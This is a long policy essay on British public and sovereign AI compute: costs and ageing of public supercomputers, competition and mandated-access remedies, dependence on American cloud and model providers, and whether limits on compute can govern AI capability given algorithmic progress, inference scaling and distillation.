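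The 200-billion-parameter model described earlier needs 12.5 million GPU-hours to train. Isambard-AI could train it in about 96 days if it did nothing else. OpenAI could train it in a little over seven hours with all the compute it was using at the end of 2025. A British university could therefore produce a respectable model of this size, but OpenAI could train hundreds of variations in the same time.

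Testing a finished model takes far less. Suppose evaluators want a million answers from that model, each 10,000 tokens long. At two operations per parameter per token, this comes to

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 4 × 10^21 FLOP

At the chip speed assumed throughout, that is about 2,800 GPU-hours, or half an hour on the whole of Isambard-AI. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real figure might be several times higher, but the job would still be small. Governments can afford enough compute for independent evaluation.

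Getting access to the model is the harder problem for evaluators. They can run an open-weight model on a public machine and examine its parameters freely. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders need the developer's permission to examine its parameters, however many GPUs they have. Public compute therefore makes safety researchers independent of developers only for models they can download or train themselves. They can learn a lot from small models about how dangerous behaviour arises in training, but some of those findings may not hold for the largest models.

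Extra compute won't help much if people lack the skills or data to use it. A policy brief by the European think tank interface argues that the EU puts too much weight on expanding compute, and India's idle GPUs partly support that criticism. Davies and Vipra also warn that programmes can serve the same small group of experienced users year after year.

### Ageing chips

Critics object that the chips a government buys lose value quickly. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 each year. At that rate, a new machine can do more than four times as much work with the same electricity as one built five years earlier. Public procurement makes the problem worse because the traditional cycle often took more than five years.

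An old GPU still does as many calculations as it did on its first day, of course, and a biologist who needs 46 of them doesn't care whether Meta has something faster. What matters is whether buying costs less than renting. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and could deliver about 38 million GPU-hours a year if it were busy 80% of the time. Assume that it draws 5 megawatts at 20p per kilowatt-hour. The cost per GPU-hour, leaving out staff, would be:

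- £1.41 if the machine lasts five years
- £2.20 if it lasts three

If the rental price stays at £2, buying is cheaper than renting for a machine that lasts five years, but more expensive for one that lasts three. But rental prices may change, and if they started at £2 and fell by 30% a year, they would average £1.11 over the five years.

The objection is a good one against buying everything at once on the assumption that the machines will last, but it is weaker against a government that buys some capacity every year and rents the rest. Davies and Vipra recommend long-term budgets that leave officials free to change what they buy, which seems right. Labour cancelled public computing plans and later revived them, which shows how far Britain has been from budgeting this way.

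### The same companies get the money

Public compute can also enrich the companies it is meant to counter. Governments spend most of an AI supercomputer's budget on chips, usually from Nvidia. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees said governments weaken their bargaining position when they ask specifically for AI hardware, because fewer companies can bid.

This is true, but the sums are too small to entrench any company. A company that gets half its revenue from its four or five largest customers does not depend on British universities for its position. The money could do more good as a first order for a new chipmaker, which Britain is trying with Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. Governments can also attach conditions to the use of public compute. Davies and Vipra found that the most common conditions require users to publish their research openly or adopt a particular licence, while few programmes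 require a share of the profits. Without conditions, a start-up could build its product on public machines and then sell itself to Google, so taxpayers would have subsidised the concentration of AI.

Vouchers are more open to this criticism. They are a reasonable way to help a small company start quickly, but they are poorly suited to reducing market power. They pay for a user to learn one cloud company's tools and store data there, and moving elsewhere when the voucher runs out may cost more than staying. Davies and Vipra conclude that vouchers alone cannot reduce a country's dependence on its suppliers. A government could limit vouchers to smaller suppliers, or pay a larger share of the bill for using them, as Canada does for domestic cloud services. Users would then have less choice and perhaps worse machines.

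### Whether more compute means a faster race

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI object that if companies and countries are already racing to build more powerful systems with too little care, more compute could make the race faster. Davies and Vipra note that many supporters of public compute justify it by the need to keep up in an "arms race" between states. The AI Now essay argues that Britain has spent a decade trying to excel in a contest whose terms other countries set, with a "myopic focus on limited criteria for AI 'success'".

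One reply is that public machines are too small to speed up frontier AI. In the short run, they may not even add to the world's compute, because chips and data centres are scarce and a GPU that a university buys may be one that a company has to wait for. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft recently cut its planned spending by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity. A government can also reserve time on its machines for safety research, as Britain does for the AI Security Institute.

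But supporters can't give this reply and also claim that public compute will challenge the big companies. A programme large enough to produce a rival to OpenAI would add another competitor to the race, perhaps one backed by a government impatient for results. The safety case for public compute is strongest when the machines are modest and used mostly for work that the companies neglect. Requiring users to release their models openly as a condition of access helps other researchers, but it is a bad idea for a model with dangerous abilities, because the release can't be undone.

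### Competition law and a share of private capacity

Competition law is a more direct remedy for market power than public compute. A regulator can block a merger, stop a dominant company from treating rivals unfairly, or make it easier for customers to leave. According to the AI Now essay, the investor Ian Hogarth asked in 2018 whether Britain should have blocked Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. An independent DeepMind would still have needed compute. A government might have been able to supply enough in 2014, but it could hardly do so for a leading developer now. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

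In July 2025 an inquiry into the wider cloud market by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure and that very few customers switched providers. It recommended an investigation into whether to give both companies "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set rules for how they behave. Such rules could cap the cost of moving data out, or stop a cloud company from giving its own AI lab better terms than a competitor's.

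Using competition law to secure fair prices for compute would help a start-up with investors far more than public compute could. It would do nothing for a university with no budget, which couldn't pay even a fair price. Competition cases also take years, and a British regulator can't order Meta to open a data centre in America. The racing objection applies even more strongly to competition law than to public compute. Three new rivals to OpenAI would weaken its market power, but each would have a reason to hurry.

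Another possibility is mandated access, where a government requires the owner of a large data centre to set aside a small part of it for research. One per cent of Prometheus is 7,600 H100-equivalents, which is more than all of Isambard-AI. Prometheus is in the United States, but Britain could require the same of companies in its AI Growth Zones. At the ratio of chips to power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, a 500-megawatt zone would hold around 460,000 H100-equivalents, and 1% of that would be 4,600, almost as many as Isambard-AI has. This would not require a new building, and the owner would have its own reasons to keep the chips up to date.

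The owner would give up computing time worth about £80 million a year at £2 per GPU-hour. Some companies might build elsewhere, and others would offer their oldest chips at the least convenient hours unless the rules prevented it. Researchers would also depend on a private operator, which might be a problem for anyone studying that operator's models. Still, 1% seems a modest contribution in return for the help that comes with a Growth Zone. Ministers have the most bargaining power before they designate a zone, and they have already designated five.

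## Sovereign compute: what a country controls when the machines are on its soil

Britain's AI Growth Zones will put very large data centres on British soil, but American companies may well run many of them, using American chips to serve American models. Whether a country controls such a data centre depends on where it is, the operator's nationality, who supplies the chips and who owns the model.

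### Territory, operator, chips and model

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) covers territory, operators and chips across the commercial cloud, but not who owns the models.

The researchers counted "cloud regions", groups of linked data centres from which a cloud company sells its services. The census covered nine companies with about 70% of the world market: Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and the much smaller Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe. The researchers checked each company's website and customer interface to find out which AI chips people could rent in each region. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the method, acknowledges that it shows which types of chip are available but not how many there are. A region with a few hundred GPUs therefore counts the same as one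 with 100,000. The census also excludes government machines such as Isambard-AI.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, and that these were in only 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training, while the other nine could offer only inference. The United States had 26 of the AI regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

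American companies ran 87 AI regions worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Only 26 regions were in the United States, so at least 61 of the American-run ones must be in other countries. If sovereignty requires a domestic company to run the data centre, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have it. Britain could not have met that requirement, because none of the nine companies in the census is British. Hawkins and colleagues accept that smaller local providers outside the census may matter a good deal in their own countries.

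According to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, only the United States and China have domestic chip suppliers, and the American share is over 95%. This is presumably the share of regions that offer American chips, since the census doesn't count individual chips.

A second study measures projects by value to account for their size. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total value, and 56% of the value of those meant for AI. Confirmed domestic operators had only 11% of the total value, but the researchers could not identify an operator for another 36%, so the domestic share may be much higher.

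The operator's nationality matters because international law recognises more than one basis for a state's authority. A state can regulate what happens on its territory, but it can also regulate its own companies when they act abroad. About 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. If American companies also operate 48% of the rest, the share over which Washington could claim authority is

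0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The 76% figure is very rough because it uses planned spending to measure computing capacity and because Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources. Richardson and colleagues also point out that a legal claim is not the same as control. The host government may object, and the company may face two incompatible orders.

### An American data centre in Britain

Suppose the data centre in the north of England from the earlier example now runs an American company's closed model, which a hospital uses to summarise patients' records. An American cloud company still owns the building and its Nvidia GPUs.

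| Who | Stop the service | Read the records | Raise the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government | Yes, but without a prepared shutdown power | With a warrant | Indirectly, through taxes and energy policy |
| Cloud company | Yes, at once | Often, unless the hospital controls the encryption | Yes, when the contract allows |
| Nvidia | Only slowly, by withholding parts and updates | No | Yes, for new chips |
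| Model's owner | Yes, at once | Depends on how it supplies the model | Yes, when the contract allows |
| US government | By an order to either American company | By a legal demand to a company that holds them | Indirectly, through trade policy |

The model is the easiest part to withdraw. Its owner can stop serving British users within hours, as Anthropic did in June under an American export control order. The cloud company could also lock the hospital's account. But GPUs already in the building would keep working if Nvidia stopped supplying Britain, though the operator would gradually run out of spare parts.

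Sanctions have already cut individuals off from American services. Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. Microsoft said it never stopped serving the court itself. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, reportedly lost her Google and Amazon accounts.

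The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for privacy and free speech online, argues that President Trump could use the same dependence to shut down the British government's computer systems. Matthias Bauer, of the European Centre for International Political Economy, is "highly sceptical" that he would. Bauer is probably right that Trump would not order a complete cut-off, because it would badly damage American companies' business abroad. Washington has much less to lose from withdrawing one model or sanctioning one institution, and it has done both.

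The power to read data has a different legal basis. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a company within US jurisdiction to hand over data that it holds or controls, even if the server is in another country. They need a warrant or another legal order, which the company can challenge in court. The Act does not give them the power to shut down a service.

In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. In March 2026 Ian Murray, then a technology minister, told MPs that his department had made no central assessment of what the Act meant for government data. He pointed out, however, that the UK had considered American access laws when it approved certain transfers of personal data to the United States. Civo, which competes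 with the American cloud companies, warns that those companies need not tell customers about a demand for their data.

Encryption partly protects the hospital's records. If the hospital keeps the keys outside the company's cloud, the company can hand over only unreadable files. But the machine has to decrypt a record before a model can summarise it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware while the chip is working on it.

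A supplier can raise prices without any dispute between governments, and this is probably the risk that most British customers will face. A contract can fix the price for a few years, but by the time it ends, a hospital may find it expensive to switch suppliers. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called ministers "worryingly comfortable" with this kind of dependence across the public sector, according to the House of Lords Library.

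### What a "sovereign" cloud changes

American companies now sell products that address some of these risks. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), divides the cloud products into three types, according to who runs the machines and whether they connect to the supplier's wider network.

In the least independent type, the American company runs everything and adds controls over where data goes and who holds the encryption keys. Microsoft and Amazon promise to go to court to fight any order to suspend their European services. That promise is useful, but in making it the companies concede that they could receive such an order.

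A local company can instead run the machines with American technology. In France, S3NS, majority-owned by the defence company Thales, uses Google's cloud software, and the joint venture Bleu uses Microsoft's. A French operator is a much harder target for a CLOUD Act demand. EU residents staff Amazon's European version, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so its legal protection is weaker.

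The most independent type of sovereign compute has no connection to the supplier's wider cloud and sometimes none to the internet. Local staff with security clearance run it, usually for defence or intelligence. It should keep working if the supplier cuts its customers off, though it will eventually need new parts and software. Amazon has built systems of this sort for British intelligence agencies.

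A British operator would therefore give the hospital real protection against a foreign demand for its records. It would not secure the hospital's access to the model unless the model's owner agreed to install a copy that the owner could not switch off. OpenAI offers governments local versions of its services, but those governments cannot inspect or modify the underlying models. OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, a large data-centre project that was supposed to strengthen Britain's sovereign AI, without any government ordering it to.

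Critics call selling such products "sovereignty washing". Meinhardt and colleagues report that sovereign AI brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. A government can become less dependent on Amazon this way but more dependent on Nvidia. That may be a sensible exchange, since Nvidia can't read the hospital's records or close its account, but it doesn't make the country independent.

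### How much compute Britain needs at home

Britain had about 3% of the world's computing power in 2025, or 1.8 gigawatts, though much of it was unsuitable for AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025). The institute, a think tank that the former prime minister founded, warned that Britain's share of AI compute could fall below 1% if it failed to build more. But 1.8 gigawatts would still be more than 1% of the world's data-centre capacity in 2030, which the forecasts it cites put at roughly 122 to 150 gigawatts. The warning therefore makes sense only if one leaves out the data centres that can't do AI work.

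The institute thinks Britain should concentrate on using AI widely and leave training frontier models to countries with more money, land and electricity. It expects most of the economic gain to come from productivity and better public services. Using AI widely still requires machines in Britain, because some data is too sensitive to send abroad and because even a friendly country might put its own users first in a shortage. The institute also argues that Britain will have more influence over AI rules if it has substantial compute, and that it should be ready in case AI becomes far more capable.

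It recommends 3 to 5 gigawatts within a decade, most of it privately funded. It rightly rejects a more ambitious plan to invest over £40 billion and reach 15 to 30 gigawatts. At the hardware prices and chip density used in the previous section, the chips for 15 gigawatts would cost about £300 billion, so private companies would have to pay for nearly all of them.

Callum Coleman and Ed Lawrence propose a narrower "sovereign inference target" in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, a post on the Centre for British Progress's blog that does not necessarily represent the think tank's view. By the end of this Parliament, Britain would have enough capacity under its own legal and operational control to keep critical public, scientific and national security work going without foreign frontier models. They address the proposal to the AI Taskforce, which Burnham set up in July under Lord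 Vallance and which the Cabinet Office announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

Their main reason is the American order in June, which cut off even the AI Security Institute, one of the few organisations that had tested Mythos before its release. They also propose "compute for access" deals, in which American companies get good terms for building in Britain and guarantee access to their models in return. The companies would then have a financial reason to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf. This might help a little, but a contract with Anthropic does not bind the US government, and in June the company had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers.

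*What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, proposes a similar target for different reasons. Britain would have enough onshore capacity for critical inference, with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and a technology programme shared with other middle powers. The reasons are practical: money is short, energy is expensive and data centres are unpopular. No single ally could pay for a full alternative to American technology, but several might be able to pay for parts of one.

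All three proposals reject a race with the United States and China, but they define success differently. American companies could build all of the Tony Blair Institute's proposed 5 gigawatts, and Britain would gain jobs, tax revenue and faster services, but little protection from US government orders. Coleman and Lawrence's target needs far fewer machines, but it would exclude most of those data centres because it requires British operational control.

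Ministers have a looser definition. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told a parliamentary committee in February that sovereignty means enough "strategic leverage" to secure continued access to the technology. He plans to obtain enough chips, buy from several suppliers and eventually "build British". This resembles the "managed interdependence" recommended by Brookings (2026), an American think tank, in which governments list their dependencies layer by layer and diversify where they can. The approach is realistic, but ministers haven't said which services must keep running if access is withdrawn, so the standard is hard to fail.

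That vagueness leaves room for the complaint that "sovereign" is mostly a way to direct public money to domestic vendors. The best evidence for this complaint comes from the EU, where the European Commission recently chose four "sovereign" cloud providers for a contract worth €180 million over six years. Barczentewicz's *Build, don't block* reports that only one of the four ranks in the top three tiers of an independent assessment of GPU clouds. The Commission scored legal and operational independence rather than technical quality, and Barczentewicz objects because a provider can do well on independence and still run a poor service.

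ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, argues that strict ownership rules in a proposed EU law would require more separation from foreign companies, when they should require stronger security. Europe can't get the chips and frontier models it needs without those companies.

British vendors promote the idea. BT commissioned a report on the economic benefits of digital sovereignty, and Civo publishes its own. Keir Starmer announced a "sovereign compute strategy" in June and presented it as support for home-grown start-ups, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). Supporting start-ups may be good industrial policy, but a grant to a chip designer with no finished product won't keep a hospital running next year. A useful test of any "sovereign" purchase is to ask which service it would keep running, and for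 how long, if a foreign supplier left.

### If foreign models disappeared overnight

Suppose Washington orders every American AI company to stop serving Britain at midnight, and they all obey. By morning, the hospital's summaries have stopped, along with the coding tools that government departments use and the systems that help banks and energy companies find security flaws.

The data centres would still have power and working chips. Ministers could perhaps requisition one under emergency legislation, but its owner could already have deleted the closed model or left only an encrypted copy, so they would get the GPUs without a usable model. Britain's own supercomputers could keep running scientific simulations and training modest models, and officials could pause some research to free machines for urgent work. But these supercomputers could not replace the closed model, because even three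 months of training on Isambard-AI would produce a model well short of the frontier.

The quickest replacement would be an open-weight model. A copy already on a British machine keeps working whatever its developer or any government decides. If the American order covered only models, British customers could also run open-weight ones in American-owned data centres. If it also covered cloud services, they could use only machines run by British or other non-American companies, and those would fill up quickly.

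The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. That delay hardly matters for summarising a patient's record or drafting a letter. It matters most in cyber defence, because attackers abroad might still have the newest models. Using a Chinese model for sensitive work also carries a risk of hidden flaws. Evaluators would have to look for them beforehand, and running the model on isolated machines would limit the risk but not remove it. A hospital can already measure how much performance it would be likely to lose with an open model by running a thousand past cases through an open and a closed model and having doctors compare the results.

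To estimate the capacity that critical services need, the government has to know how many tokens they process at the busiest time. Then

GPUs needed = tokens per second × 2 × parameters ÷ useful operations per GPU per second

Generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training does. If each GPU manages 10^14 useful operations a second, a quarter of the training speed used earlier, it can handle 250 tokens a second when running the same 200-billion-parameter model.

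If 500,000 doctors, nurses, police officers and officials each used 10,000 tokens in the busiest hour, counting both the documents the model reads and the answers it writes, the total would be about 1.4 million tokens a second. That would need roughly 5,600 GPUs, slightly more than Isambard-AI has. Adding 5,000 AI agents that monitor networks and repair software, each using a million tokens an hour, would require another 5,600. Doubling the total, so that either of two sites could carry the whole load, brings it to about 22,000.

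At the hardware price used in the previous section, this reserve would cost around £480 million, excluding buildings and staff. It would draw about 24 megawatts, less than half a per cent of the government's 6-gigawatt target. It is affordable, and researchers could use it in normal times as long as critical services had first claim on it.

But the inputs are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the number of agents. With 50,000 agents instead of 5,000, Britain would need about 122,000 GPUs, costing £2.6 billion. That is more than AIRR's entire target for 2030. The government can't set a sensible inference target until it decides which automated work is critical, and that is harder than counting doctors. Coleman and Lawrence want the taskforce to identify the critical infrastructure and publish a figure within its first six months, which would mean by late January 2027.

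Even a small reserve of compute would strengthen Britain's position before any supplier withdrew service. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* recommends that countries without a full AI industry pool a minimal amount of compute, because a supplier can ignore the rules of a country that has nothing to fall back on. The reserve would also help Britain in ordinary price negotiations.

The services also have to be able to use the reserve. Software written for one company's model may give worse answers with another, or fail to use its usual tools. Coleman and Lawrence want critical public systems to be able to move between model providers. The only convincing proof would be to switch a working hospital to the reserve for a day and see what fails.

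## Does control of compute give control of AI?

A government with its own reserve of GPUs can keep its services running. Some supporters of compute policy also hope that a state which controls the chips can influence how AI develops. Sastry and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. They point out that AI needs chips, data, algorithms and skilled people, and argue that chips are by far the easiest of these to govern.

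### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A site like that needs permits and a large power supply, and may be as big as several football fields. Analysts can usually find it on satellite images, though a few data centres are underground, and the images don't show which model is running inside.

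The owner of a chip can withhold it. The cloud company in the English example can lock out a customer in minutes, and while one customer is using a GPU, nobody else can use the same capacity. Published ideas are harder to withhold, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Inspectors can also count chips, which would tell them far more than counting researchers. If they find 5,000 GPUs of the speed assumed earlier, they know the cluster can perform at most about 5 × 10^24 useful operations in a month, which rules out some training runs.

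Finally, very few companies can make the chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated. A government that wants to trace new chips therefore has only a few factories to watch.

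These properties belong to large groups of specialised chips. Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave consumer hardware alone, partly because monitoring it would be a serious invasion of privacy.

### Seeing, steering and enforcing

The simplest use of these properties is to see who can build what. If the cloud company had to report that a customer had booked 5,000 GPUs for 104 days, officials would know about a large model before it existed. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international register of chips, which would show where new ones went.

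A government can also direct resources towards work it considers useful. Britain does this on a small scale by reserving time on AIRR for the AI Security Institute. More ambitious versions include a joint international laboratory.

The most demanding use of control over compute is to enforce rules. A cloud company could refuse computing time to a developer who had not submitted a required safety audit. More speculatively, chipmakers could limit how many chips can work together, or the largest training runs could require the consent of several parties. The paper's 19 authors disagree about which of these ideas are desirable.

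A regulator needs only a rough link between compute and capability to identify which AI developers matter, but it needs a much closer link to enforce a limit on compute. A rule that permits 500 GPUs and forbids 501 makes sense only if the danger rises with the number of GPUs.

### How closely capability follows compute

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many tests into a single score and publishes it beside an estimate of the model's training compute. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative because OpenAI has not disclosed the figure.

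| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 116 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 131 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

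The two Llama models come from the same developer and month, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of compute. The larger one used 32 times as much compute and scored about 13 points higher. More compute does make models more capable, but the best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so a 32-fold advantage equals roughly one year of general progress.

Training compute and performance are only loosely related across models from different dates and developers. GPT-4.5 used nearly six times as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored 12 points lower. Gemma 3 outperformed GPT-4 with a ninth of the compute.

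General test scores don't measure danger either. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after training with fewer than 10^23 operations. At the speed assumed earlier, 10^23 operations take about 70,000 GPU-hours, which AIRR's Open Access route could supply. The AI researcher Sara Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", in a passage quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

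### How long a fixed limit lasts

Each year developers need less compute to reach a given capability, because their methods and data improve. This is usually called algorithmic progress, and nobody knows its rate with any precision.

The best-known older estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only the main training run. It put the fall at about threefold a year, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, and it wants governments to be able to halt AI development.)

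Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate using 179 models and 38 sets of tests. They gave each model a capability score, C, and assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, while k averaged 0.168. If C stays fixed, the compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of

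e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which comes from only three Llama families of four models each. Using only the newest family gives about 20 instead of 6. Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's estimate is higher, at 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the least compute known to be enough for a capability that somebody has already achieved, which is the relevant measure for a limit meant to keep that capability out of reach.

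These figures depend heavily on which models in the table are compared. Compute fell ninefold in the two years from GPT-4 to Gemma 3, or threefold a year. It fell elevenfold in under six months from GPT-5 to Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly lower. That would be about 170-fold a year, which is not credible as a long-run rate.

Now take the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, whose training run needed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5,000 GPUs for 104 days. Suppose a government decides that a model this capable is dangerous, and forbids any run more than a tenth as large. The limit works until developers become ten times as efficient. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, that takes

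years = log(10) ÷ log(r)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | How long the limit works | GPUs needed for the same model after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 years 4 months | 625 |
| 3× | 2 years 1 month | 185 |
| 10× | 1 year | 5 |
| 50× | 7 months | Less than 1 |

By Epoch AI's best guess, the limit would be out of date in a year. After three years, five GPUs in a single server could train the same model in 104 days. The case for governing compute depends on dangerous training runs needing large buildings and a lot of power, but by then they would no longer need either.

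The government could keep lowering the limit. But to preserve the tenfold margin for three years, it would have to ban runs of more than 1,250 GPU-hours, an eighth of what a beginner can get through AIRR's Gateway route. Long before the limit fell that far, the rule would cover much ordinary university research.

There is good reason to think a limit might last longer than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help most when developers train at very large scale: the switch to the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Epoch AI reports that in one comparison of old and new designs, the newer one was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

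If that pattern holds, a small operator gains much less from a new idea than Google does, and restricting compute would also slow the discovery of better methods. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23. They also left out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks explain a good part of recent progress. The result is a reason to doubt the fiftyfold figure, but it doesn't justify expecting a fixed limit to last a decade.

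### Longer reasoning, copied answers and published models

A limit on training compute also misses much of what happens after training. Models now give better answers to hard questions by reasoning at length first, which uses more inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests as a rule of thumb that using ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as using five times as much training compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

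This is quite cheap for a single question. At the inference speed assumed in the previous section, a 1,000-token answer from the 200-billion-parameter model takes a GPU four seconds. Ten thousand times that is 11 GPU-hours, which costs about £22. A service that answered a million questions a day this way would spend £22 million a day. A limit on training therefore constrains someone with a few difficult problems less than someone who wants to serve millions of users.

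Ord notes that extra reasoning helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and that many techniques stop helping after a certain point. Even so, *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends using compute thresholds only as a first screen, because no existing legal threshold attaches any duty to inference.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a large cluster without owning one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines it as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges.

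It is unclear how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. Distilled models also get much worse as they get smaller. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 80% on a mathematics competition. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

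American developers have a commercial interest in making accusations of distillation, so such accusations call for some caution. When US officials said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had relied on distillation, researchers replied that there was no good evidence for this, according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). If the researchers are right, Moonshot came close to the American leaders mostly through its own work, which would also weaken the case for relying on control of compute.

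Control of compute gives a government even less control over open-weight models. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while one copy can run on a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, no government can get them back. Even a developer who never releases a model has no reliable way to prove that every copy is gone.

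Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American closed model on one index after 93 days but was still 11 or 12 points behind the leaders on another, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

Estimates of America's lead over China can go out of date quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important tests, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports. Those tests were not all about cyber-attacks, so Amodei may still have been right. But a policy that relies on a full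 year's lead would be unwise.

### Training over several sites

Operators usually keep all the GPUs for a training run together, but researchers at large companies and smaller groups are finding ways to train with less communication between machines. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), reinforcement learning, which now takes up more of the training process, is easier to spread out because it needs fewer updates between machines.

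A run still needs the same amount of compute. A regulator with a complete count of chips would find the same total, but one who watched only the biggest buildings might miss the run. Barnett suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough. If it weren't, governments could monitor smaller clusters too, but that would make tracking chips harder and more intrusive.

Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres. Distributed training is a stronger reason to start counting chips while this remains true than to give up on counting them.

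### What the largest clusters still decide

Sastry and colleagues anticipated the objection about efficiency. They note that reaching a given level of capability takes less compute every year, while training at the frontier takes more. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, the largest runs would use 125 times as much compute after the three years it takes the example run to shrink from 5,000 GPUs to five.

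The leading AI companies are spending heavily on compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. By November, the largest known AI data centre was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Few companies can build on that scale, and such sites take about two years to build, so a government can tell well in advance which companies might train the next leading model.

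The total compute a company controls is probably a better guide to its prospects than the size of any one training run. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat another OpenAI model that was trained with far more compute. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI, and a company with enough compute to run many experiments is more likely to find better methods. This helps a regulator who wants to monitor the leading companies, but it's a problem for one who wants to limit individual runs.

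Controlling compute can also delay AI development, and the formula for the fixed limit gives the length of the delay. Taking away 90% of a developer's chips would set it back by a year if efficiency improves tenfold annually, or by about two years if it improves threefold.

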